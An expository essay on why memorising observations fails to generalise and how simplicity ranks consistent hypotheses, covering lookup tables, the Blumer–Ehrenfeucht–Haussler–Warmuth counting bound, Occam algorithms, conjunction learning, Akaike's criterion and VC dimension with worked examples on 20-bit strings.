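# Why memorising the observations is not learning, and how simplicity is used to rank hypotheses that fit

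## How a hypothesis can fit every observation and still predict badly

Occam's razor, named after the medieval theologian William of Occam, is the principle that, other things equal, one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. It is standard advice in science for choosing between theories that explain the observations equally well. Textbooks of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs derive general rules from examples, also refer to it regularly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, judges that neither philosophers of science nor machine-learning researchers have managed to justify the principle, and proposes a new justification.

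For any finite list of observations, a table that records them is a hypothesis that fits perfectly, but it is not a reliable guide to anything outside the list. Other hypotheses fit the same observations and also predict new cases very well. Separating the useful hypotheses from the useless ones therefore requires a criterion other than fit, and simplicity is the best-known candidate.

### The basic terms

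Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the field's vocabulary through the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The *domain* is the set of all cases a hypothesis could be applied to, which here means every papaya the newcomer might meet. The *sample* is the finite list of cases already observed, each with its correct label, such as the papayas the newcomer has tasted and marked "tasty" or "not tasty".

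A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a label to every case in the domain, including the cases nobody has observed. "A papaya is tasty when it is orange and slightly soft" is a hypothesis. "The three papayas I ate on Monday were tasty" is not, because it gives no label for a fourth. A hypothesis is *consistent* with a sample when it agrees with every observation in it; a rule that gets 29 of 30 tasted papayas right is not consistent. (Statisticians also use the word for a long-run property of methods, which is a different thing.)

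The *true error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new case drawn from the same source as the sample. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, the hypothesis that none are tasty has a true error of 70%. The newcomer cannot calculate this figure because it depends on papayas not yet tasted. The newcomer can only count the hypothesis's mistakes on the sample. A hypothesis *generalises* when its true error is low.

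The idea of a common source assumes that one fixed probability distribution produces every case, past and future, and that the outcome of one draw does not change the odds for the next. Picking each papaya at random from the whole island's crop comes close to such *independent draws*, but picking them all from one tree does not, since fruit from one tree tends to be alike. The newcomer need not know the distribution, but it has to stay the same. Sterkenburg notes that experts disagree about how often real problems meet this condition. A source that changes after the learning is over puts the definition of true error in doubt. Even when the assumption holds, the newcomer might happen to taste only bad papayas, so any guarantee about prediction from a random sample can hold only with high probability.

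Finally, the *size* of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. Suppose the language has eight words for colour and four for softness, and every hypothesis has the form "tasty exactly when the colour is X and the softness is Y". Naming the colour takes three bits and naming the softness takes two, so each hypothesis has a size of five bits. Sizes depend on the language, which is why the definition requires stating it first.

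### A thousand observations of 20-bit strings

Suppose each case is a string of 20 bits. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings, and each is equally likely on every draw. The correct label is "yes" when bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off, and "no" otherwise. Each condition holds for half of the strings, so a quarter of them, 262,144, have the label "yes". The learner does not know this rule and sees only 1,000 labelled strings, about 250 of them with the label "yes".

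A *lookup table* stores each observed case with its label and gives a fixed default answer, here "no", to all others. It is consistent with the sample, but it would have been consistent with any other sample too, so its fit gives little reason to expect good predictions. The stored cases cover less than 0.1% of the domain, and the table mislabels exactly the "yes" strings missing from the sample. The chance that 1,000 draws all miss a given string is (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000, or about 99.9%, so the expected true error is 99.9% of the quarter of strings labelled "yes", which comes to 24.98%.

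The rule that labels every string "no" has a true error of 25%, and someone could adopt it without looking at any observations. Compared with that rule, using the thousand observations reduces the true error by about 0.02 percentage points.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct the same failure for papayas, with the tasty fruit occupying half of the range of colours and softnesses. A hypothesis that memorises the sample and answers "not tasty" elsewhere makes no mistakes on the sample but has a true error of one half. Colour and softness vary continuously, so a finite sample covers a negligible part of the domain, and memorising does no better than a constant answer. They add, as an exercise, that such a hypothesis can be written as a polynomial instead of a table. The polynomial is minus the product of the squared distances from a new papaya to each of the stored tasty ones. It is zero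 at those stored papayas and negative everywhere else, so the rule "tasty when the polynomial is not negative" reproduces the memorised answers exactly.

### How many hypotheses fit the sample

The default answer "no" was arbitrary, and a great many other choices would also have fit the sample. A hypothesis assigns one of two labels to each of 1,048,576 strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 hypotheses in all. Suppose the 1,000 observed strings are all distinct, as they are in about 62% of such samples. The sample then fixes 1,000 labels and leaves 1,047,576 open, so 2^1,047,576 hypotheses fit it, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

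With n binary features, there are 2^n possible cases. A hypothesis assigns one bit to each case, so there are 2^(2^n) possible hypotheses. Each distinct observation fixes one of a hypothesis's 2^n bits, and the bits for unobserved cases can still take any value.

For every possible pattern of labels on the unseen strings, some hypothesis consistent with the sample produces that pattern. Exactly half of the consistent hypotheses label any given unseen string "yes", and the other half label it "no". Each consistent hypothesis has a mirror image that agrees with it on the sample and contradicts it everywhere else. The true rule's mirror image fits all 1,000 observations but mislabels 99.9% of new cases. The average true error of the consistent hypotheses is just under 50%, so a learner who picked one at random could expect to do about as well as by tossing a coin.

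Each new string observed halves the number of consistent hypotheses, but those that remain still split evenly on every unseen string. More observations therefore eliminate hypotheses without giving any reason to choose among the rest, which all fit the sample equally well. This is a finite case of David Hume's point from 1739–40, quoted in *Limitations*, that even the constant conjunction of objects in the past gives no reason to infer anything about objects beyond experience.

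Predicting from a sample therefore requires something besides the sample to choose among the hypotheses that fit it. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method choose one consistent hypothesis over another. A preference for small hypotheses is one example. The table's default answer is another, though a poor one.

### What it costs to write a hypothesis down

Storing a sample takes a lot of space. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, gives the size as n + 1 bits per observation, with n bits for the case and one for its label. In the example, each observation takes 21 bits, so 1,000 observations take 21,000 bits and 2,000 take 42,000. The instructions to search the list and fall back on the default add a fixed number of bits.

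The true rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. A conjunction can require each of the 20 bits to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. A 32-bit number is enough to identify any one of them, whether there have been ten observations or ten million.

The list can be made much shorter. The default answer already covers the "no" cases, so we can delete them and all the labels, keeping only the 250 or so "yes" strings, which take 5,000 bits. Sorting these strings and recording only the gaps between them reduces the total to roughly 3,400 bits, about the minimum for an arbitrary set of 250 strings. The list is still a hundred times as long as the conjunction, and each further "yes" case adds about 13 bits.

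Kearns and Vazirani describe the difference as one of compression. Anyone with the observed strings and a consistent hypothesis can recover the labels. The conjunction therefore encodes 1,000 labels in 32 bits. The full table uses 21,000 bits to encode the same labels, so it compresses nothing, and Kearns and Vazirani would not expect such a hypothesis to have any predictive power.

| Hypothesis | Mistakes on the sample | True error | Approximate size |
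|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off | none | 0% | 32 bits |
| Lookup table, default "no" | none | 25.0% | 21,000 bits |
| Lookup table, default "yes" | none | 74.9% | 21,000 bits |
| True rule on the sample, its opposite elsewhere | none | 99.9% | 20,000 bits |
| "No" for every string | about 250 | 25% | a few bits |

The hypothesis in the bottom row is the shortest in the list, but it contradicts a quarter of the sample. Occam's razor, as applied here, ranks only the hypotheses that fit, so being short does not count in its favour.

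### Why the size of the domain matters

A lookup table has zero true error if it covers every possible input and its entries are right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a programmer who needs the products of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and can store all 10,000 answers. In the discussion below the post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) concedes that there is little interesting difference between such a complete table and any other way of computing the same answers.

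Even the 20-bit domain is small by this standard, since a complete table needs one bit per string, or about 131 kilobytes, which any smartphone can hold. But the learner lacks the observations to fill it. With uniform draws, it takes about 727,000 observations to halve the table's error. The conjunction doesn't need this coverage, because it gives an answer for every string once it is written down.

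Each additional bit doubles the domain and so halves the share that a given sample covers. Strings of 100 bits give about 10^30 cases, of which a thousand observations cover less than one part in 10^27, so a lookup table returns its default answer in almost every case. By contrast, the number of bits needed to specify a conjunction has risen from 32 to 159.

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out some extreme cases of memorisation while debating whether a machine could pass for a person by looking up its replies. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a book for adding up twenty ten-digit numbers by lookup alone. It would need 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. A book with only 10^20 answers, about the most anyone could store when Levesque wrote, would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.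 Instructions for adding digit by digit and carrying fit in a pamphlet and work for every list. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates that even a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length (about 10^-35 metres), could hold a table of possible conversations only up to about 37 seconds long. Making the universe ten times as old would add less than a second.

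On a large domain, almost all of a lookup table's mistakes are on inputs nobody has observed, and its perfect record on the sample is almost no evidence of how well it will predict on those inputs.

### When a program is too short to be a table

Suppose an observer can't see inside a program, only its answers and its length. The observer can't tell from any finite set of answers that the program isn't a lookup table, because a table can reproduce any finite set. But the observer can tell from the length, because a table must contain an entry for every input the observer tries, while a rule stays the same length however many inputs there are.

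Harwood calculates the shortest table that could do the job. Let the table have M entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let the i-th distinct entry occur k_i times. To save space, replace each entry by a codeword. If the program is to read the codewords without separators between them, their lengths l_i must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−l_i) to be no greater than 1. In effect there is a limited supply of short codewords, and giving one entry a short one forces others to take longer ones. The total length is smallest when l_i = log2(M/k_i), so that frequent entries get short codewords and rare entries long ones. The whole table then takes

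L = Σ k_i log2(M/k_i) bits.

This leaves out the routines that encode, decode and search, so a working table of this kind will be longer.

Harwood describes a program of one million bits that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. If all the tested inputs and outputs differ from one another, about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out that the program is looking them up in a table. For the 20-bit example, with 1,000 distinct strings, 250 labelled "yes" and 750 "no", the formula gives a table size of about 12,800 bits. The 32-bit conjunction is far smaller than that, even with a short routine for applying it, so it cannot be storing the thousand observations one by one.

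A program shorter than the bound must use some regularity in the cases tested, but, as Harwood points out, it may still compute a different function that happens to agree with the intended one on those cases. For example, a program could follow the true rule except on one string outside the sample. Naming that string adds about 20 bits, so the program is still short and fits every observation, but it gives the wrong answer for that string.

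Readers of the post also objected that nearly all real programs mix tables and rules. A program might take the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a table of ten entries. Levesque's pamphlet for addition is also a mixture, built around a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits. Harwood answers that a pure table has a separate row for each input, while in the last-digit program infinitely many numbers share a row, and the step that sends them there captures something real about the function.

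McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, shows how to turn a program into a lookup table step by step, provided it runs for a limited time and can receive only finitely many different inputs. One adds a separate branch for each possible input, works out in advance what the program would do in that branch, and repeats this for the next input until only a tree of ready-made answers remains. None of these steps changes the program's behaviour, and the program doesn't obviously stop being a rule and become a table at any of them. McDermott is defending the possibility that a gigantic table might be intelligent, but the construction also suggests that there is no sharp line between rules and tables.

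The critics seem to be right that there is no clear line between a table and a rule, but Occam's razor works without one. It ranks programs by size, so a program that is half table and half rule gets an intermediate score. McDermott's transformation would make a program too large to exist.

A defender of the razor has the harder problem of explaining why the shorter of two consistent hypotheses should predict better. Size is a property of how a hypothesis is written, and anyone who knows the language can measure it. True error depends on cases that the source has yet to produce. Nothing in their definitions connects size to true error, and the example doesn't connect them either, because its correct rule was short by stipulation. If the labels had followed the lookup table instead, the table would have had a true error of zero and the conjunction would have been wrong about a quarter of the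 time. Kearns and Vazirani find it unsatisfying for a notion of learning to reward succinct descriptions of past observations, since science aims to predict future ones. They offer one explanation by proving that, when the observations are drawn independently, succinct description does lead to good prediction.

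## The counting argument for short hypotheses

Kearns and Vazirani take their explanation from a 1987 paper, also titled *Occam's Razor*, by the computer scientists Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. There are few short hypotheses, because there are few short strings of bits in which to write them. A hypothesis with a high true error can fit a large sample only by luck, and when there are few candidates, it is unlikely that any such hypothesis will fit. A short hypothesis that fits a large sample therefore probably has a low true error.

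The 1987 theorem uses a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, now known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learning algorithm must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis with low true error, whatever source the cases come from. It must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem is that any polynomial-time method of finding a nearly shortest consistent hypothesis is a learning algorithm in this sense.

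### The proof

Let ε be the largest true error the learner will accept, and call a hypothesis bad if its true error is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels a new case correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, it labels all of m cases correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. A hypothesis with a true error of 10% fits ten cases about 35% of the time. It fits a hundred cases about once in 38,000 samples, and a thousand cases less than once in 10^45.

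These figures hold for a hypothesis that someone names before drawing the sample. A learner picks a hypothesis after seeing that it fits the sample, so it needs to know the chance that at least one bad hypothesis in the hypothesis class H fits. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. H contains |H| hypotheses, so at most |H| of them are bad, and the chance that at least one bad hypothesis fits the sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.

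Since 1 − ε is never more than exp(−ε), this chance is at most |H| exp(−εm). Now choose a probability of failure δ that the learner can live with, set the expression equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits the sample has a true error no greater than this. The probability refers to the drawing of the sample, so with δ = 0.05 at most one sample in twenty is misleading. The learner can choose among the consistent hypotheses by any method. Haussler (1986) noted in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that even someone who finds a short enough conjunction by chance can rely on it, provided that it fits a large enough sample.

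The proof assumes that H is fixed before anyone sees the sample and that the sample is drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. It assumes nothing about which strings the source is more likely to produce.

The length of hypotheses limits how many there can be, because there are only 2^s strings of s bits. If each hypothesis in a class H takes s bits, ln|H| is at most s ln 2, or about 0.69s. Conversely, as Scott Aaronson observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), one can number the members of any finite class using log2|H| bits each, rounded up. The proof uses only the number of hypotheses, so it applies to any equally small class, and critics have used this as an objection.

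### The bound for the 20-bit strings

There are 3^20 conjunctions on 20 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is 22.0. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. For 1,000 observations the bound is (22.0 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 2.5%. A learner who finds a conjunction that fits all 1,000 strings can be 95% confident, in the sense just given, that it mislabels at most about 2.5% of new strings.

The same calculation for other classes gives very different results:

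| Hypothesis class | ln\|H\| | Bound on true error, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis named in advance | 0 | 0.3% |
| Conjunctions on 20 bits | 22.0 | 2.5% |
| Conjunctions on 100 bits | 109.9 | 11.3% |
| Hypotheses of 3,400 bits | 2,357 | 236% |
| Hypotheses of 21,000 bits | 14,556 | 1,456% |
| All hypotheses on 20 bits | 726,817 | about 72,700% |

A probability can't exceed 100%, so the last three bounds are useless. They include the bounds for the full lookup table, at 21,000 bits, and for its most compressed form, at about 3,400 bits. The full table grows in proportion to the sample, so its bound stays above 1,400% no matter how many observations the learner collects.

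The bound for conjunctions rises much more slowly as the domain grows. Increasing the string length from 20 bits to 100 multiplies the number of possible strings by about 10^24, but raises the bound only from 2.5% to 11.3%. With about 4,500 observations, the bound returns to 2.5%.

The argument does not assume that the true rule is short. Suppose 1,000 distinct strings were each labelled by a coin toss. The chance that any of the 3.5 billion conjunctions would fit all the labels is less than one in 10^291. The learner would almost certainly find no conjunction that fits, and so would have no guarantee. The theorem gives a reason to trust a short consistent hypothesis if the learner finds one, but no reason to expect that one exists.

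Aaronson presents the counting theorem to philosophers as a partial answer to Hume, since it describes a class of situations in which induction works with high probability. The theorem gets its result by restricting the learner to a small class of hypotheses beforehand and assuming that the source stays the same, without changing the even split among all the consistent hypotheses. Hume would presumably have asked for a justification of the assumption about the source, which the proof doesn't provide. Aaronson also passes on a caution from the philosopher Agustín Rayo that simplicity can mean things other than short description, such as assuming that fewer kinds of thing exist. The theorem doesn't apply to simplicity in that sense.

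### A separate bound for each size

So far every hypothesis in the class gets the same bound, whether it has two conditions or twenty. This justifies trusting the class but doesn't rank its members. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) proves a version that does, by dividing the allowed failure probability δ unequally among the hypotheses.

The learner first fixes a language whose descriptions need no separators, so that the Kraft–McMillan inequality keeps the sum of 2^(−size) over all hypotheses to at most 1. The learner then allows each hypothesis h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−size(h)). These allowances add up to no more than δ, even if the language can express infinitely many hypotheses. By the same steps as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent h satisfies

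true error of h ≤ (size(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 observations, each extra bit raises the bound by about 0.07 percentage points. A consistent hypothesis of 32 bits has a bound of 2.5%, and one of 100 bits has a bound of 7.2%. At about 350 bits the bound reaches 25%, which is the true error of a rule that ignores the sample and always answers "no". Beyond that length, fitting the sample no longer guarantees a lower error than that rule's.

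The description language has to be chosen before the sample is seen. Someone who chose it afterwards could give the lookup table a one-bit description and claim an excellent bound for it. Even when the language is chosen in advance, the choice affects which hypotheses count as short.

These are upper limits, and a long hypothesis may well predict better than a short one. However, Langford shows that nobody can improve the bound much in general without further information about the problem. In his construction, each case is a list of bits, and each hypothesis repeats one of the bits as its answer. Each bit disagrees with the correct label, independently of the others, just often enough to bring the matching hypothesis's true error up to its limit. The bound then fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% when δ is 5%.

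The construction relies on hypotheses whose errors are independent. In many real classes, hypotheses overlap, so a sample that makes one look too accurate does the same for similar ones. Adding the probabilities of being misled by each hypothesis then counts the same unlucky samples many times, which makes the bound too pessimistic. Langford's extreme case is a class whose members are all the same hypothesis, for which the bound for a single hypothesis would be the right one.

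Bounds of this kind are often too loose to use, but Langford got informative ones by measuring a hypothesis's length by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made to reach it. His bounds on the error rate were below 100% on every data set he tried, and on some of the smaller data sets they were tighter than the bound he got by setting aside a fifth of the data for testing.

### Occam algorithms

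A learner needs some method of finding short hypotheses, and the theorem is generous about how short they have to be. Let n be the number of bits in each case, let c be the true rule that produced the labels, and let size(c) be the length of its shortest description. Kearns and Vazirani define an *Occam algorithm* as one that, for some constants a ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ b < 1, always returns a hypothesis h that is consistent with the sample and satisfies

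size(h) ≤ (n × size(c))^a × m^b.

The first factor allows a longer hypothesis when the cases are longer or the true rule is more complicated. With a = 2, for instance, the hypothesis may be as long as (n × size(c))², far longer than the true rule. The second factor lets the hypothesis grow with the sample, but more slowly than the sample does.

The condition b < 1 excludes the lookup table. A table's size is proportional to m, so for any a and any b < 1, a large enough sample will push the table over the limit.

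The same condition is enough to guarantee learning. Write K for (n × size(c))^a. The algorithm's possible outputs then number roughly 2^(K m^b), and the part of the bound that depends on their number is

0.69 × K × m^b / m = 0.69 × K / m^(1−b).

If b is below 1, the denominator grows without limit as observations accumulate, so this part shrinks towards zero. If b equals 1, the denominator is always 1 and further observations make no difference.

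Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, sum up the theorem roughly as "in order to learn, it suffices to compress". But the compression has to keep improving as the sample grows. If an algorithm's hypotheses were always half as long as the list of labels, its error bound would never fall below 35%. Their own version of the theorem requires the ratio of the number of labels to the hypothesis's length to increase with the sample size.

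They also give an explicit sample size. To get a true error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for m to be at least as large as both (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and

(2 ln 2 × K / ε)^(1/(1−b)).

If K = 32 and ε = 10%, the quantity in brackets is about 444. An algorithm with b = 0, whose hypotheses never grow with the sample, then needs 444 observations. With b = 0.5 it needs about 197,000, and with b = 0.9 about 3 × 10^26. The exponent 1/(1−b) goes to infinity as b approaches 1, and so does the required sample size. The theorem covers every b below 1, but its guarantee is useful in practice only when b is fairly small.

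Board and Pitt (1990) proved a partial converse, that many learnable classes have an Occam algorithm. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthens their result.

### Learning a conjunction

Suppose the learner in the 20-bit example knows that the true rule is a conjunction but doesn't know which one. Kearns and Vazirani describe a simple method. The learner starts with a hypothesis that includes all 40 possible conditions. This hypothesis requires every bit to be both on and off, so it labels every string "no". The learner then ignores the "no" strings in the sample and, for each "yes" string, deletes every condition that the string violates.

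The first "yes" string violates one condition from each pair, which leaves 20. The learner never deletes "bit 3 on" or "bit 7 off", because every "yes" string satisfies both. The other 18 conditions are superfluous, and each later "yes" string has an even chance of violating any given one of them. After ten "yes" strings, or about 40 observations, the expected number of superfluous conditions still in the list is 18/2^9, about 0.035. The learner therefore has at least a 96% chance of having found exactly the true rule.

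The bound of 2.5% for 1,000 observations looks very conservative by comparison, because it has to hold for every source, including those that almost never produce the strings needed to remove an unnecessary condition.

The hypothesis that remains always fits the sample. It labels the observed "yes" strings correctly because every condition they violate has been deleted. It labels the "no" strings correctly because it still contains every condition of the true rule, so it rejects every string that the true rule rejects. It also never takes more than 32 bits, so the procedure is an Occam algorithm with b = 0.

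The method's guarantee gets weaker as the strings get longer, even if the true rule stays short. With 1,000-bit strings and a true rule of only two conditions, ln|H| is about 1,099, so 1,000 observations give a bound of 110%. Haussler's remedy is to shorten the rule left after the deletions, this time using the "no" strings.

Each condition that survives the deletions rules out the observed "no" strings that violate it. The goal is to find a few conditions that together rule out all the "no" strings. This is an instance of the *set cover* problem, which is to cover every item using as few of the given sets as possible. Haussler's greedy method keeps the condition that rules out the most "no" strings, sets those strings aside, and repeats with the remaining "no" strings until none are left. It then drops all the other conditions. The "yes" strings are still labelled correctly, because removing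 conditions from a conjunction can't change a "yes" to a "no".

Suppose the true rule has k conditions. Together they rule out every "no" string, so at each step at least one of them rules out 1/k or more of the "no" strings that remain. The greedy choice rules out at least as many. After i steps, at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)^i of the "no" strings is left. After about k ln m steps, this is less than one string, so none remain, and the resulting rule has at most about k ln m conditions.

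When k is 2, each step removes at least half of what remains, so ten conditions are enough for 1,000 observations. There are 2,000 possible conditions on 1,000 bits, so naming one takes 11 bits and the whole hypothesis takes 110. The bound is then 7.9%, compared with 110% for the deletions alone. The hypothesis still grows with the sample, but only with the logarithm of m, slower than any power of m.

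Kearns and Vazirani mention a further refinement by Warmuth, which stops the greedy search once the conjunction mislabels fewer than εm/2 of the "no" strings. The conjunction then has about k ln(2/ε) conditions, a number that no longer depends on m, but it may make a few mistakes on the sample.

Shortening a hypothesis doesn't always improve the guarantee. Li and colleagues consider true rules that mention nearly every bit. Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the true rule has 90 conditions. The deletion method never removes a true condition, so its possible outputs differ only in what they require of the other ten bits, which leaves about 3^10, or 59,000, possibilities. With 1,000 observations, this gives an error bound of 1.4%, compared with 11.3% when one counts all 3^100 conjunctions. Li and colleagues conclude that, contrary to common belief, the plain deletion method is often better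 than Haussler's. Haussler's method has the advantage when only a few bits matter, the case he designed it for.

### Why the hypothesis need not be the shortest

The greedy method may keep ten conditions where two would have been enough. Applying Occam's razor more strictly would mean finding the consistent conjunction with the fewest conditions. Haussler proves that this problem is *NP-hard* by showing that it is equivalent to finding a smallest set cover. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP.

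The case for hardness here doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such problems take to solve. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. The algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, in less than exponential time. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP.

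The 1987 theorem requires only a "nearly minimum" hypothesis because of this difficulty. Two years later, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, gave an example using points in a plane, some labelled "yes" and some "no". Each hypothesis is a collection of upright rectangles, and it classifies a point as "yes" if the point lies in at least one of them. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that cover all the "yes" points and none of the "no" points is NP-hard. The paper therefore uses a greedy method to find a hypothesis that is "simpler rather than simplest". This hypothesis can have more rectangles than necessary, but few enough for efficient learning, by a version of the theorem that also applies to infinite classes.

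For some kinds of hypothesis, it is computationally hard to find even one that is close to the shortest that fits the observations. A *finite automaton* is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent automaton whose number of states is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible. If the smallest has s states, no such algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than s², or even s^100, states for all large s.

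Automata may still be learnable, because finding a short hypothesis is only one way to learn. Pitt and Warmuth conclude that any efficient algorithm for learning automata must produce very large hypotheses, unless P equals NP. Even if a short consistent automaton exists, and the counting theorem gives reason to trust its predictions, a learner may have no practical way of finding it.

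## The flexibility argument and the trade between fit and simplicity

The counting bound fails for an infinite class of hypotheses, because ln|H| is then infinite. Yet many infinite classes seem usable. There are infinitely many straight lines in a plane, but someone who finds a line with 500 "yes" points on one side and 500 "no" points on the other has some reason to expect it to label further points correctly. The usual explanation is that lines are inflexible. A straight line can separate the two labels in only a tiny fraction of the ways of labelling 1,000 points, so if the labels were random, a separating line would be very unlikely to exist. Lookup tables can fit any labelling, so fitting the observed one gives no support to that class. On this view, simplicity is a property of a class of hypotheses, and a class is simple when it can fit few of the possible sets of observations.

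### Popper and the fitting of curves

The philosopher Karl Popper put forward a version of this idea in the 1930s. He held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, and he equated a theory's simplicity with how easily observations could falsify it. Two measurements can never refute the theory that a straight line relates two quantities, because a line passes through any two points with different inputs, but a third measurement can. If the theory also allows parabolas, refuting it takes at least four. Popper took the number of measurements a theory can always fit as its complexity, and thought this matched the number of adjustable parameters. A line has two, its slope and its height at zero, and a parabola has three.

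Any m points with distinct inputs lie on the graph of some polynomial of degree m − 1 or less. For each observed input x_i, the product of the fractions (x − x_j)/(x_i − x_j) over all the other observed inputs x_j equals 1 at x_i and 0 at every other observed input. Multiplying each product by the value measured at its x_i and adding up the results gives a polynomial that passes through every point, whatever the measured values were.

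Suppose the true relation is y = 2x, but each measurement contains a random error. Measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0.3, 1.8, 4.1, 5.7 and 8.2. The closest straight line misses all five points, by up to 0.29, and predicts 9.9 at x = 5, where the true value is 10. The polynomial of degree 4 passes through every point but predicts 16.3. Its extra bends follow the errors in these five measurements, and new measurements will have different errors. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

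### Akaike's criterion

On the traditional view, the data do not indicate which form of curve to fit, so the choice has to come from simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argue that the data can support the choice. They rely on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

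The result concerns the predictive accuracy of a class of curves, such as all straight lines. This is how well, on average, the member that best fits one sample will fit new data from the same source. The measure of fit is the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the measured values, once one has assumed how large the random errors tend to be. (For continuous quantities it is a probability density.) Akaike's estimate of the expected predictive accuracy is

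maximum log-likelihood − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters.

The subtraction corrects for a bias. Fitting a parameter to the sample also fits it to some of the sample's random errors. On average, this raises the log-likelihood on that sample by half a unit and lowers it by the same amount on new data, where the errors are different. The fit to the sample therefore overstates the fit to new data by about one unit per parameter.

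Suppose the errors in the five measurements above are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Degree of polynomial | Parameters | Maximum log-likelihood | Akaike's estimate | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 1 | −217.0 | −218.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 (a straight line) | 2 | −1.4 | −3.4 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.8 | −3.8 | 10.6 |
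| 3 | 4 | −0.8 | −4.8 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0 | −5.0 | 16.3 |

The straight line has the highest estimate. The constant has fewer parameters, but its simplicity doesn't make up for how badly it fits. The calculation doesn't assume that the truth is likely to be simple, which is why the argument interested philosophers. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls it "quite a revelation" for a field that had treated simplicity as an obscure notion requiring great insight to apply.

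The argument assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, with inputs in the same range, so the estimate does not strictly cover the prediction at x = 5. It also assumes that the fitted parameters vary approximately normally from sample to sample. This generally requires a large sample, though in this example normal errors of known size make the estimate correct on average even for five points. Norton's analysis focuses on a further assumption, that a member of the class under test generated the data. Even an estimate that is correct on average may be well off for the sample in hand.

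According to Sterkenburg, philosophers now mostly agree that such methods offer limited lessons for science at large. For example, Akaike's criterion does not explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Statistical learning theory has two advantages over the criterion. It measures flexibility without counting parameters, and it gives bounds that hold with a stated probability for a sample of a given size.

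### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of hypotheses *shatters* a set of cases when, for every way of labelling those cases "yes" or "no", the class contains a hypothesis that gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set that it shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite. The initials stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded the theory.

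Straight lines in the plane, with either side as the "yes" side, have a VC dimension of 3. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings. A line can separate any one corner from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, and that covers all eight. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, a line cannot separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, a line cannot separate that point from the rest. If all four points lie in a row, a line cannot give them alternating labels.

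In the example of 20-bit strings, the conjunctions have a VC dimension of 20. They shatter the set of 20 strings that each have exactly one bit on, because a conjunction can reject any chosen group of these strings by requiring the bits that are on in them to be off. They shatter no set of more than 20 strings. The class of all lookup tables shatters every finite set of cases, so its VC dimension is infinite on an infinite domain.

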